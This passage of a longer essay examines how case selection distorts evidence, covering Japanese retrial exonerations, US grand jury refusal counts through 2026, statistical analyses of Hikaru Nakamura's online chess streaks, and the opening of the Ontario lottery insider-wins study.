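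In another case, the Fukui District Court correctly acquitted Shoshi Maekawa of murder in 1990. A high court convicted him on appeal in 1995, and he served his sentence before being acquitted at a retrial in July 2025. The main evidence was the testimony of acquaintances, which the district court disbelieved and the high court accepted. The case was marginal in the sense used in the example of the thousand suspects, and the high court resolved it in favour of the prosecution.

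Hakamada was the fifth person sentenced to death in postwar Japan to be acquitted at a retrial, after four in the 1980s. Defenders of the system can point to how small that number is. The sociologist David Johnson, whose research in the 1990s documented how carefully Japanese prosecutors choose their cases, has since argued that the system also has a culture of denial, in which police, prosecutors and judges find it so hard to admit that wrongful convictions happen that they rarely look for them and resist reopening old cases. If he is right, the number of exonerations is filtered evidence, because a low count could mean that the courts made few errors or that officials were reluctant to find them.

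The law on retrials, unchanged since 1948, makes such errors hard to find. It sets no general rule on when prosecutors must disclose evidence to a convicted person who wants a retrial, and it lets prosecutors appeal when a court grants one. A court first ordered a retrial for Hakamada in 2014, and he was acquitted ten years later. Hiromu Sakahara, who had confessed to a robbery and murder, died at 75 while serving a life sentence, and his family continued his case. Prosecutors decided in June 2026 to withdraw their claim that he was guilty, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan's Life Prisoner for 'Robbery and Murder' Acquitted Only After Death*.

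In March 2025 the justice minister asked an advisory council to review the retrial rules, and the following month its members agreed that the law needed revision, as The Japan Times reported. By June 2026 the reform was still under discussion, and the Sakahara case was influencing it. Disclosure of evidence is the part of the reform that matters most for the conviction rate, because an old verdict can usually be checked only against evidence that prosecutors hold and the trial court never saw.

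## United States grand juries and refused indictments

In the United States, federal prosecutors generally cannot charge someone with a felony until a grand jury agrees. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, who decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime took place and that the person named committed it. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict someone at trial. If at least 12 jurors vote for the charge, the grand jury returns an indictment. If not, lawyers call the result a "no true bill".

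The grand jury hears only one side. The prosecutor picks the witnesses and documents, advises the jurors on the law and drafts the indictment. No judge presides, no defence lawyer may enter the room, and the proceedings are secret. Lawyers often repeat a remark by the New York judge Sol Wachtler that a prosecutor could get a grand jury to indict a ham sandwich. Grand juries also work quickly. In 1994 federal grand juries indicted an average of about four people per session, and the average session lasted about five hours, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Grand jury and grand juror utilization in U.S. District Courts*.

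### Eleven refusals in 2010

The statistic usually cited is that federal grand juries refused to indict in 11 of 162,000 cases in 2010. ABA Journal's *Grand juries almost always indict, federal stats show* repeats it from the news site FiveThirtyEight. The 11 matches the official table, but the 162,000 is not a count of grand jury decisions.

Both numbers come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2013), part of the Justice Department. In the year to September 2010, federal prosecutors finished with 193,021 suspects and declined to prosecute 30,670 of them, leaving about 162,000. But magistrates, the junior federal judges who handle minor crimes, resolved the cases of about 69,000 of those suspects, mostly immigration matters, and minor charges do not need a grand jury.

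A better denominator is the 87,482 defendants whom prosecutors charged with felonies in 2010, which gives about one refusal per 8,000 defendants instead of one per 15,000. This is still somewhat too large, because some defendants waive their right to a grand jury, usually as part of a plea deal. In the last decade for which the Bureau published such figures, refusals peaked at 23 in 2007, when prosecutors began 68,413 criminal cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). On any of these figures, grand juries approved more than 99.9 percent of the indictments prosecutors sought.

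### What a weaker set of cases should do

One explanation for why grand juries rarely refuse to indict is judging bias, meaning that jurors hear only the prosecutor's side and approve whatever charges the prosecutor proposes. The other is case selection. Prosecutors who bring only cases they expect to win at trial, as Japanese prosecutors do, will easily meet the lower standard of probable cause. The Justice Department's manual tells federal prosecutors not to bring charges unless the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict.

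The 2010 figures show a lot of selection. Prosecutors dropped 7,127 suspects for weak evidence, about 650 for every one a grand jury refused to indict. If they had sent all 7,127 to grand juries, and the grand juries had refused to indict one in ten, there would have been more than 700 refusals instead of 11, but the indictment rate would still have been above 99 percent.

The two explanations predict different results if prosecutors start bringing weaker cases. Refusals will stay near zero if grand juries approve anything, but should rise if the old record came from selection.

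### The refusals since August 2025

In August 2025 President Trump ordered a surge of federal agents and troops into Washington, and prosecutors there began charging street crime aggressively. Three grand juries refused to indict Sydney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an FBI agent during an immigration operation, according to a Reuters report quoted in Techdirt's *Federal Grand Jury Refuses To Indict DC Sandwich Thrower*. Another grand jury refused to indict a man on a felony charge for throwing a sandwich at a federal agent. Grand jurors also refused to indict two people charged separately with threatening to kill the president. By September 2 the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, had counted at least seven refusals in five cases. Lawfare reported that prosecutors in Los Angeles had already failed to get some indictments over immigration protests.

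In December, grand juries in Norfolk and then Alexandria, Virginia, refused to indict Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, for mortgage fraud. Another grand jury had indicted her in October, but a judge threw out that indictment because the prosecutor who obtained it held her post unlawfully. On February 10, 2026, a Washington grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video reminding service members that they could refuse illegal orders.

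Grand juries were still refusing to indict in late 2026. On October 27, a Washington grand jury declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, over her 2022 testimony to Congress about the Capitol riot, according to Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026). Three days later, grand jurors in the same city refused to indict a person whom prosecutors accused of voting in two places in 2024. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026) cites a New York Times report of this refusal, which was based on four unnamed people.

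By mid-September 2026, federal grand juries had refused to indict in at least 18 cases over about a year and a half, according to CREW, a watchdog group that has often opposed the administration. The two refusals in October bring the total to at least 20. The legal site Just Security points out that the public can't know the full number because many of the proceedings are under seal.

Twenty refused indictments in about a year and a half is about 13 a year, close to the 11 in 2010 and well below the 23 in 2007. The older counts came from prosecutors' internal records, while the new one includes only cases that leaked or appeared in court papers. The counts therefore aren't really comparable, and the totals alone don't show a national rise.

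The number of refusals in one place is better evidence. The country has 94 federal districts, so even the 2007 total averages one refusal per district about every four years. Washington had at least seven within weeks. People who worked in the system also found so many refusals strange. A former federal prosecutor writing for CAFE could remember only one in his office in nearly 17 years. John Jones, a federal judge for almost 20 years, could not recall any, according to The Washington Times (2026), although a judge would not necessarily have heard about them all.

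### Whether the cases or the jurors changed

Grand jurors are ordinary citizens, and their opinion of federal prosecutors may have changed over the same months as the cases did. The refusals would strongly support the case-selection explanation only if the cases alone had changed.

There is good evidence that the cases brought to grand juries changed. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said in March 2026 that she was willing to accept a refusal "because I'll take all the crimes and put them in", according to Fox News' *Federal judge temporarily changes grand jury rules*. This comes close to saying that her office had relaxed its screening. Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a law firm's analysis, cites reports that political appointees bypassed the Justice Department section that normally reviews cases against elected officials. It calls the old indictment rate a product of "survivor bias"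 because the rate covered only cases that had passed internal review.

The types of charge also fit this explanation. In 2010 prosecutors declined to prosecute 89 percent of suspects investigated for threats against the president, compared with 36 percent for assault, 28 percent for weapons offences and under 1 percent for immigration offences. Prosecutors had therefore usually dropped cases of threats against the president before a grand jury saw them.

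Cases that collapsed for other reasons give a check that doesn't depend on jurors. Schulkin, Goodman and Khan (2026), in *D.D.C. Cases Dismissed*, list Washington prosecutions that ended in dismissal, including several for assaulting officers and a gun case that lasted one day. If the jurors' mood were the only thing that had changed, there would be no reason for so many cases to fall apart in front of judges. (It would help to know how many did so in earlier years.)

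But some refusals are hard to explain by weak evidence. The sandwich throw was on video. CBS News reported that one of the two people charged with threatening the president had allegedly written on Instagram that she was willing to kill him, and described how. The jurors seem more likely to have thought the charge excessive, or to have distrusted the people bringing it, than to have doubted that she meant it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro faces grand jury problem*, Pirro and some legal experts have wondered whether Washington's jurors were nullifying, which means rejecting a charge for reasons other than the evidence.

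Dislike of the administration can't be the whole explanation, because grand juries indicted two of the president's best-known critics, the former FBI director James Comey and the former national security adviser John Bolton. A third possibility is that experienced prosecutors had left and their replacements presented sound cases badly. A former prosecutor in the Washington office described it as hollowed out, with inexperienced and overworked staff. Even this explanation would count against the idea that grand juries approve anything, since a grand jury that did so would indict however badly the case was presented.

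To tell whether grand juries refuse indictments because cases are weaker or because jurors' attitudes have changed, researchers need situations where only one of these differs. Drug trafficking cases might provide one, if prosecutors still screen them as they did before 2025. A rise in refusals in those cases, especially in cities where the administration is unpopular, would suggest that jurors' attitudes had changed. If grand jurors in districts that voted heavily for Trump also refused weak cases against protesters, distrust of the administration would be an unlikely reason.

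Most of the known refusals are in unusual cases in places where many people dislike the administration, which is the least informative combination. According to Mondaq's analysis, the two Virginia refusals rule out a purely local explanation. They show that refusals aren't limited to Washington, but Norfolk and Alexandria both vote Democratic, as does Los Angeles. One grand jury indicted James in October and two refused to in the same case in December, so some of the variation may depend on who happens to be on the grand jury. News coverage also affects which refusals become known, since a reporter is far more likely to hear about one involving a member of Congress than one involving a drug dealer.

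The refusals rule out the strongest form of the ham sandwich theory, at least for the grand juries of 2025 and 2026, because citizens who heard only the prosecutor still refused to indict, sometimes three times in a row. They are weaker evidence about 2010. Case selection probably explains most of the older record, but the main evidence for this is that prosecutors themselves dropped thousands of suspects. Nobody knows how many of those suspects the grand jurors of 2010 would have refused to indict.

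### How a refusal drops out of the count

If a grand jury refuses to indict, prosecutors can present the case again, to the same grand jury or a new one, as they did with Reid. If each panel independently had an even chance of refusing, three attempts would produce at least one indictment 87.5 percent of the time. This is best-of-N, except that the prosecutor can stop at the first indictment. The Bureau lists its 11 refusals among its reasons for declining to prosecute, so it would have counted a suspect as prosecuted if one grand jury refused to indict him and another indicted him.

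Prosecutors in Washington could also turn to the grand juries of the city's local court. After a federal grand jury refused to indict in a gun possession case, they obtained the indictment from a local one. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui refused to accept it and called the manoeuvre "unseemly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rebukes Prosecutors For ‘Unseemly’ Grand Jury Maneuver* (2025).

A lesser charge can also keep a grand jury's refusal out of the figures. After a grand jury refused to indict the sandwich thrower, prosecutors charged him with a misdemeanor, which does not require a grand jury. A trial jury acquitted him, according to The Independent's *Jeanine Pirro’s inability to indict Democrats seen as a ‘stunning’ failure*. In a table like the Bureau's, he would still be one of the 162,000 suspects whose cases prosecutors did not decline.

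Prosecutors may also try to skip the grand jury. In October 2026 they charged Comey through an information, a document that only prosecutors sign. The rules allow this for a felony when the defendant waives indictment, which Comey had not done. In *Another Really Bad Day in Court for Trump*, Vance (2026) suggests that they expected a grand jury to refuse. Vance is a former US attorney and a critic of the administration, and she is inferring the motive. If she is right, prosecutors avoided a likely refusal that would otherwise have been counted.

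Other refusals leave no public record. Under the traditional rule, printed in U.S. Reports' *Rules of Criminal Procedure*, the foreperson must tell a magistrate about a refusal only if charges are already pending, so the court may never learn of a refusal to indict someone who has not been charged. Even when charges are pending, prosecutors can be slow to tell the court. In Reid's case they waited days, and a magistrate judge said this broke the court's rules, according to the ABA Journal.

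In March 2026 James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in Washington, ordered grand juries there to report every refusal to indict to a magistrate judge for the next 120 days, whether or not charges were pending. The reports stayed under seal. In September 2026 CREW asked the committee that drafts the federal criminal rules to require such notices in every district. It also wants anonymous totals from across the districts. Those totals could show whether the cases or the jurors changed only if they were broken down by charge and included every presentation to a grand jury. Otherwise a case that two grand juries refused and a third approved would appear only as an indictment.

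## Hikaru Nakamura's winning streak in online chess

In November 2023 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura finished a run of 46 three-minute games on Chess.com with 45 wins and one draw, a score of 45.5 out of 46. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, posted the score on his blog without naming the player and wrote that "everyone would find this interesting". Readers took him to mean that Nakamura had secretly consulted a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human.

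Kramnik soon named Nakamura and wrote that he had found many other improbable results. But he told the New York Times that this was "not an accusation" (Dylan Loeb McClain, *Elite chess players keep accusing each other of cheating*). Nakamura replied that Kramnik was "cherry picking". Chess.com's founders defended Nakamura in *Regarding Recent Accusations* (2023), saying they had run nearly 2,000 fair-play reports on his games and found no cheating. The company is hardly neutral, since Nakamura is one of the most popular chess streamers in the world.

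Two people may have selected the games behind this record. Nakamura chose many of his opponents, and Kramnik chose which of Nakamura's games to talk about.

### Forty-six games out of 57,421

In July 2024 Chess.com's chief executive asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, to examine the streaks. The company supplied the data but did not pay him. The fullest account of his work is Rosenthal (2025), *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*. By then Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site in ten and a half years, winning 45,409, drawing 4,943 and losing 7,069.

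Rosenthal uses coin flips to show why the total number of games matters. The chance of 12 heads in 12 flips is 1 in 4,096, so a friend who does it on the first try looks suspicious. If the friend instead flips the coin 10,000 times, the flips contain 833 separate blocks of 12, and the chance that at least one block is all heads is 1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^833, or 18.4 percent. This figure is too low, because a run can start in the middle of one block and end in the next. When Rosenthal simulated 10,000 flips a thousand times, 69.8 percent of the simulations contained a run of at least 12 heads.

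Diao's *Fast Algorithm for Calculating Probability of Chess Winning Streaks* (2025) gives a way to calculate such chances without simulation. Let P(m) be the chance that the first m games contain no run of k wins. A win in the next game completes the first such run only if the player won the previous k − 1 games, lost the game before those, and had no run of k wins earlier. If every game has the same chance w of a win, then P(m + 1) = P(m) − P(m − k) × (1 − w) × w^k. Applying this formula flip by flip to the coin's 10,000 flips gives about 70.5 percent, close to the result of Rosenthal's simulation.

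Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. A pattern is less surprising when it could have turned up in many places. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who develops statistical tests for cheating at chess, illustrates the effect with his own Wordle scores in *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?* (Regan, 2023). Over five days he solved three of the daily word puzzles in two guesses and the other two in three guesses. Multiplying the usual frequencies of these scores gives odds of about 67,500 to 1 against. But the same scores in any of ten orders would have struck him equally, and he had played almost 500 puzzles. He then drew one set of 500 random numbers from a website and found several similar clusters.

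### From ratings to simulated careers

To apply this to chess, Rosenthal needed the chance that Nakamura would win each game. Chess.com gives every player a rating, which it updates after each game. Rosenthal took 293,047 games by seven top players, grouped them by the difference in rating, and fitted a curve to White's average score in each group. If White's rating is A and Black's is B, the expected score for White is

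S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B + 18)/381)).

The 18 represents White's small advantage from moving first. A player with White who is rated 350 points above his opponent should score about 0.90 per game.

Because that score mixes wins and draws, Rosenthal fitted a second curve for the chance of a draw, D = 0.120 × e^(−((A − B + 19)/417)²). A draw is worth half a point, so the chance of a win is S − D/2. In the same example, White draws about 5 percent of the time and wins about 87 percent.

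Rosenthal also had to check whether the games were independent. A player on a hot streak might do better than his rating suggests for several games in a row, and a frustrated one might do worse. For each of Nakamura's games, Rosenthal subtracted the expected score from the actual one and looked for a correlation between these differences in nearby games. He was surprised to find almost none. Nakamura's actual scores correlated slightly from game to game, at nearly 0.1, but changes in ratings and opponents seem to explain this. A positive correlation would have made long streaks more likely, so assuming independence does not favour Nakamura.

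However, the check averages over ten years, so it can miss a few unusual evenings. In an earlier version, *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2024), Rosenthal noted that the overall record might not reveal a short burst of unusually good play in one intense match.

Next he defined a streak as the longest possible sequence of games with no losses and at most one draw. He chose this definition to include the disputed run, but he also tried counting only unbroken wins and reached similar conclusions. Nakamura had 8,069 streaks under the main definition. Most were short, but 226 lasted at least 30 games.

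For each streak, Rosenthal calculated a raw probability, the chance of doing that well in exactly those games, given the ratings and who had White. In the disputed 46 games, Nakamura beat his expected score of 40.4 by about five points, which had a raw probability of about 1 in 521. Ten of his other streaks were less likely. The least likely, a run of 41 games in March 2020, had a raw probability of about 1 in 6,943 but had attracted much less attention.

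Finally, Rosenthal simulated all 57,421 games 10,000 times, keeping the same opponents, ratings and colours and drawing each result at random according to his formulas. In 45 percent of the simulations, the rarest streak was at least as rare as Nakamura's rarest. He also compared the second-rarest through twenty-first-rarest streaks.

| Raw probability | Nakamura's streaks at least this rare | Simulated careers with as many |
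|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,943 | 1 | 45.0% |
| 1 in 5,248 | 2 | 20.1% |
| 1 in 3,058 | 3 | 18.3% |
| 1 in 2,437 | 4 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 521 (the disputed run) | 11 | 25.9% |

The lowest of the 21 figures, 12.3 percent, is above the 5 percent threshold below which statisticians usually consider a result surprising, and the lowest of 21 figures will tend to be low by chance. So an honest player with Nakamura's ratings and opponents could easily have produced these streaks.

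This result does not show that Nakamura played fairly. By a rough extrapolation from the 45 percent, a single streak would need a raw probability of around 1 in 80,000 for fewer than 5 percent of simulated careers to match it, so this method would not have caught him if he had cheated for one evening and produced a 1-in-521 run.

### The strength of the opposition

A long streak may depend more on the opponents than on the player. A player with a 90 percent chance of winning each game wins 61 in a row about once in 600 attempts, compared with about once in 800,000 at 80 percent.

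Nakamura's longest streak was 121 games, almost all played on one day in December 2018. His rating averaged 3,016 and his opponents' averaged 1,579, the level of an ordinary amateur. The formula gives a player with that 1,437-point advantage a 99.985 percent chance of winning a single game. Rosenthal puts the raw probability of the whole streak at 12.8 percent, so it is far less remarkable than the disputed run of 46.

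The 12.8 percent also shows why he had to calculate game by game. If all 121 opponents had been at the average rating, Nakamura would have had about a 98 percent chance of completing the streak. Most of the risk must have come from a few much stronger opponents, which a calculation based on the average rating would miss.

Kramnik asked why Nakamura had so many more long streaks than Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. Nakamura had 21 streaks of at least 25 games with a raw probability below 1 in 200, and Carlsen had one. But Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, less than a tenth of Nakamura's total, and against much stronger opponents. He outrated them by an average of 242 points, while Nakamura outrated his by 400. Nakamura had played 3,286 games against people rated 2,000 or below, compared with 30 for Carlsen.

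Part of the difference is deliberate. Rosenthal mentions Nakamura's apparent practice of "farming", or seeking out lower-rated opponents. This is case selection, which breaks no rule. It would mislead anyone who judged him by the length of his streaks, but a calculation based on ratings accounts for it.

By Diao's figures, modest changes in opposition greatly change the chance of a long streak. A player whose chance of winning each game varies evenly between 85 and 100 percent has about a 60 percent chance of winning at least 100 in a row at some point in 30,000 games. If the range starts at 80 percent instead, the chance of even 97 straight wins is about 10 percent.

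### Kramnik's objections

Kramnik called the 2024 report "completely ridiculous" (Svensen, 2024, *Professor Finds Nakamura’s Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*, Chess.com). He accused Chess.com's chief executive of giving Rosenthal the wrong data, and he later posted two videos of criticisms, some of them substantial enough that Rosenthal redid the analysis.

One concern was that Rosenthal had mixed games at different speeds. One-minute and three-minute games are quite different, and Chess.com rates them separately. Rosenthal therefore refitted the curves to three-minute games alone and simulated Nakamura's 35,449 games at that speed. In 46.2 percent of the new simulations, the rarest streak was at least as rare as Nakamura's actual one.

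Kramnik also objected that the curves had been fitted partly to Nakamura's own games. If Nakamura had cheated, his results would have made winning streaks look more normal. Rosenthal refitted the curves without Nakamura's games, and the share rose to 54.8 percent.

Another complaint concerned early 2024, when Nakamura played 230 games in two days and won 59 in a row. His opponents in those 59 games were rated 524 points lower on average, and the raw probability of winning all 59 was 1 in 158. Rosenthal separately simulated the three-minute games from January to July 2024 and again found nothing unusual.

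The remaining technical dispute was over the rating formula. Chess.com uses Glicko, which accounts for the uncertainty in each player's rating, while Rosenthal's curve is closer to the simpler Elo system. He could not use Glicko because the company did not provide the uncertainties. He argues that his curve matches the actual results well, and that any other formula that did so would give similar answers.

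This is reasonable for the simulations, which apply the same formula to the real career and the simulated ones. The raw probabilities are less stable. For the same 46 games, Rosenthal obtained 1 in 830 in 2024, then 1 in 521 with his improved formula, 1 in 231 using only three-minute games, and 1 in 192 after leaving Nakamura's games out of that set. Any single figure for the streak could therefore be off by a factor of about four.

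The re-analyses also contain an odd result that Rosenthal does not discuss. Nakamura's moderately rare streaks in three-minute games were less impressive than those in most simulations. In several comparisons, more than 98 percent of simulated careers did better, though these comparisons overlap so heavily that they amount to roughly one surprise. Perhaps the formula slightly overstates his chances of winning. If so, the simulations contain too many streaks, which makes real ones look more ordinary than they should and the test a little too lenient. This would not make Nakamura's record suspicious.

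### Cheating that has already raised the rating

These calculations all take the ratings as given, but the ratings come from the same games that are under suspicion. Suppose a player's true strength is 2,950, the same as his opponents', but he uses an engine just enough in every game to play at 3,300. At first he wins far more than his rating predicts. As he wins, his rating climbs, and once it reaches 3,300 the formula gives him an expected score of 0.89 instead of 0.50. From then on, his long streaks look normal for his rating.

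Leaving Nakamura's games out of the curves does not solve this, because the curves then show how other players' ratings relate to their results, but the calculation still uses Nakamura's own rating to predict his results.

Rosenthal writes that Nakamura's rating might be inflated and that he did not investigate this. He adds that someone who cheated consistently might never arouse suspicion in a study of streaks, and that someone who cheated in every second game would have few long streaks, because he would lose many of the honest games. He concludes only that the streaks are unsurprising if the ratings are right.

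Nakamura lost 7,069 games, about one in eight, so he cannot have been using a strong engine at full strength all the time. He is also among the best players in the world in person. Svensen describes him in 2024 as the world number two in both classical and blitz chess. An inflated online rating would be a much greater worry for somebody who had only played online. Repeating the simulations with ratings from in-person blitz games would be useful, although many of his opponents don't have one.

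Nakamura's moves are better evidence than his results. Regan measures how closely a player's moves agree with the choices of several engines, compared with what is expected of a player of that strength. He expresses the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the expected level. For the 46 games, Nakamura's scores were between 0.6 and 1.7, within the normal range. He then played six more games against his last opponent in the run and lost two. With those games included, the scores fell to between −0.2 and 0.5.

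Regan also estimated how well each side had played. Nakamura was 50 to 75 rating points above his usual level, barely more than the margin of error, while his opponents were more than 200 points below theirs. Some of that drop is expected, because selecting a run of 45 wins also selects games in which the losers played badly. But if an engine had produced the streak, the main change should have been in Nakamura's moves. He could still have had help at a few critical moments, which is hard to detect in 46 games by any method.

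### From a rare streak to a probability of cheating

Even if the figure of 1 in 521 were correct, it would not mean that there is a 1 in 521 chance that Nakamura was honest. That inference is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the evidence. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) accuse Kramnik of this mistake in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*.

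They compare his reasoning with the prosecution of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution argued that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million, a figure it reached by wrongly treating the deaths as independent. Even with a correct figure, the prosecution would have needed to compare it with the chance that a mother murders two of her children, which is also tiny.

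Maharaj and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule. They base their prior on a remark by the former world champion Viswanathan Anand that online cheating must be about "1 in 10,000". They estimate how often an honest Nakamura would have such a run from his rating, which was about 366 points above his opponents' average. The Elo formula converts that gap into a 0.8916 chance of winning each game, so the chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is 46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084, or about 0.0286. They assume that a cheat would be certain to produce the run.

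If there were one cheat for every 10,000 honest players in Nakamura's position, about 286 of the honest players would have a run like his, and so would the cheat. The odds that a player with such a run is honest would then be 286 to 1, a probability of 99.65 percent. With one cheat for every 500 honest players, the odds would be about 14 to 1, a probability of 93.5 percent.

These percentages depend on a generous estimate of the streak's probability. The calculation treats 45 wins and a draw as no better than 45 wins and a loss. It also uses Nakamura's expected score, which counts each draw as half a win, as his chance of winning. Rosenthal's figure of 1 in 521 is about 15 times lower, and putting his figures into the same formula gives quite different percentages.

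| Chance of the streak for an honest Nakamura | One cheat per 10,000 honest players | One cheat per 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0286 (Maharaj and colleagues) | 99.65% honest | 93.5% honest |
| 1 in 231 (Rosenthal, three-minute games) | 97.7% honest | 68% honest |
| 1 in 521 (Rosenthal, all games) | 95.0% honest | 49% honest |

The prior is doubtful as well. Chicago Booth's *Did a US Chess Champion Cheat?* reports Anand's remark as an estimate of the share of games that involve cheating, but the paper uses it as the share of players who cheat. If one game in 10,000 involves cheating, and cheaters cheat in one game in 100, then about one player in 100 is a cheater. Chess.com said in 2023 that it had closed the accounts of four players in the top 100. The top 100 changes over time, so this doesn't mean that 4 percent of them cheat, but it suggests a rate well above 1 in 10,000.

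With a prior of 4 percent and a streak probability of 1 in 521, the formula implies that Nakamura almost certainly cheated. That answer is wrong because, as Nakamura had objected, the calculation treats the 46 games as though nobody had picked them.

To correct it, one should ask how likely an honest Nakamura was to have at least one streak this rare somewhere in his career. His 57,421 games contain about 1,248 separate blocks of 46. If each block has a 1 in 521 chance of being such a streak, the chance of at least one is about 91 percent, even without counting runs that cross from one block to the next. The chance for a cheat is at most 100 percent, so the existence of the streak multiplies the odds of cheating by at most 1.1. Someone who began with a 4 percent probability that he cheated should end no higher than about 4.4 percent.

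Maharaj and colleagues defended Nakamura but conceded too much to his accuser. Their high probability of innocence came mainly from a low prior probability of cheating, when the evidence would have left almost any prior nearly unchanged.

### Whether it matters who picked the games

Maharaj and colleagues deliberately left selection out of their analysis. They argue that Nakamura's complaint about cherry-picking is itself fallacious because it violates the likelihood principle, under which only the probability of the observed data matters, and data that might have appeared but didn't are irrelevant.

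The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who also favours Bayesian methods, illustrates the principle in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited*. Someone who tosses a coin and gets nine heads followed by a tail may have planned to toss it ten times or to stop at the first tail. If the coin's chance of heads is p, the probability of this sequence is p^9 × (1 − p) under either plan, so the evidence about p is the same.

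A traditional significance test gives different answers for the two plans. If the plan was to toss ten times, a fair coin produces at least nine heads 1.1 percent of the time. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, it produces at least nine heads 0.2 percent of the time. The difference comes entirely from results that nobody saw, which is why many Bayesians reject such tests.

Under the principle, an experimenter may keep going until he has proved his point, as long as he reports everything. Maharaj and colleagues apply this to Kramnik. Wagenmakers replies that Kramnik's choice was nothing like a stopping rule, because the other games were real and everyone could look them up. An analyst who follows the principle ignores results that never happened but must use all of the observed data, so if anything the principle supports Nakamura.

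Choosing a run because it looks suspicious and then testing whether it is suspicious also uses the same data twice. Wagenmakers gives three ways to avoid this. An analyst can include all the games, give a good reason why Nakamura would have cheated in these 46 and no others, or use the streak to form the hypothesis and test it on different games. Regan's six extra games are a small example of the last method, and they made the streak look less unusual.

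Bayesian Spectacles also quotes, with approval, a ChatGPT answer outlining a Bayesian test for a burst of cheating. The test compares a model in which Nakamura's form follows his rating throughout with one in which his chance of winning rises for some stretch of games. Since nobody knows in advance where the stretch begins or how long it lasts, the second model has to spread its probability over all possible starting points and lengths. A run of 46 games then counts as evidence for cheating only if it is striking enough to make up for the thousands of other places where it might have occurred.

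### Kramnik's answer

Kramnik responded that the post missed the point, because he had found several suspicious streaks, not just one. In Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited II*, Wagenmakers agrees that this was true, and finds it strange that Maharaj and colleagues reprinted Kramnik's table of streaks but analysed only one.

But choosing several streaks has the same flaw as choosing one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and keeps only the runs of at least five tails. Each has a chance of 1 in 32, so ten of them together seem to put the odds against a fair coin at about a million billion to one. Yet 10,000 tosses will contain roughly 150 such runs. Rosenthal's simulations are a better answer to Kramnik's point, because they compare Nakamura's 21 rarest streaks with the 21 rarest in each simulated career.

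Wagenmakers doubts that results alone could provide much evidence about whether Nakamura cheated. Nakamura is so much better than most of his opponents that he would win nearly every game with or without an engine. So he has little to gain from cheating, and discovery would ruin his reputation. This argument about motive is weaker than the statistical one, since strong players have cheated before. In 2022, Nakamura supported Carlsen against Hans Niemann, a young grandmaster who admitted to cheating online.

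Kramnik later made similar insinuations about other players, including the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American Daniel Naroditsky, who died in October 2025. In July 2026 the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, according to The Indian Express' *Vladimir Kramnik banned for 2 years*. The commission's findings against him included bullying and unfounded accusations of cheating. Kramnik called the verdict unlawful and said he would fight it.

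The commission did not rule on Kramnik's statistics. Sports.ru's *FIDE на год дисквалифицировала Владимира Крамника за нарушение кодекса этики* quotes the commission as saying that it could not reach a final view of his method because he had not fully disclosed it. Rosenthal had the same difficulty two years earlier. Kramnik's first video briefly showed some probabilities for Nakamura's streaks, and Rosenthal offered to examine them if Kramnik sent him a written account of how he had calculated them.

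## Lottery retailers and repeat winners

In July 2001 Bob Edmonds, an elderly man from Coboconk, Ontario, asked a shop clerk to check two lottery tickets. One had won $250,000. The clerk did not tell him and later claimed the prize herself. Edmonds fought for more than three years before the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation (OLG), the agency that runs the province's lotteries, paid him $200,000 on condition that he keep the case secret.

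Journalists at The Fifth Estate, a programme on Canada's public broadcaster, the CBC, wondered whether there were other such cases. In 2006 they asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, who later simulated Nakamura's chess career, whether ticket sellers were winning too often. Chess.com could give him every game Nakamura had lost, but nobody records who buys losing lottery tickets, so he had to estimate how many tickets the sellers had bought.

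### Two hundred prizes where 57 were expected

Between 1999 and mid-2006, the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation (OLG) paid 5,713 prizes of at least $50,000, and 214 of them went to "insiders", mostly people who sold tickets. *Analysis of Insider Ontario Lottery Wins* (Rosenthal, 2006) had details for 158 of the insiders, and 148 of them were store owners or employees. At that rate, sellers won about 200 of the 214 prizes.

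If nobody cheats, sellers' share of prizes should about match their share of ticket spending. A CBC survey of 200 outlets suggested that Ontario had about 36,000 sellers, but an OLG executive had testified that there were "50,000 or 60,000", so Rosenthal also tried 60,000. He used the survey to estimate that sellers spent an average of $370 a year on tickets, rounding up to allow for sampling error. This was about 1.5 times the $249 spent by the average adult. At that rate, 60,000 sellers would spend $22.2 million a year, or 1 percent of total sales of $2.22 billion, and would be expected to win about 57 of the 5,713 prizes.

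To find the chance of 200 wins when 57 are expected, Rosenthal used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. The answer was less than one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion, and newspapers across Canada reported it. But that result depends on the estimate of 57 expected wins, which was much more doubtful than the arithmetic.

### Whether sellers simply play more

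Days before the broadcast, the OLG told the CBC that there were really 140,217 sellers. That figure included about 39,000 former employees, whose wins would not have counted as insider wins. Removing them leaves 101,174. The OLG also commissioned its own survey, which found that sellers spent 1.9 times as much as the general population. It argued that sellers favoured games with better odds of a large prize and knew more about which instant games still had prizes left.

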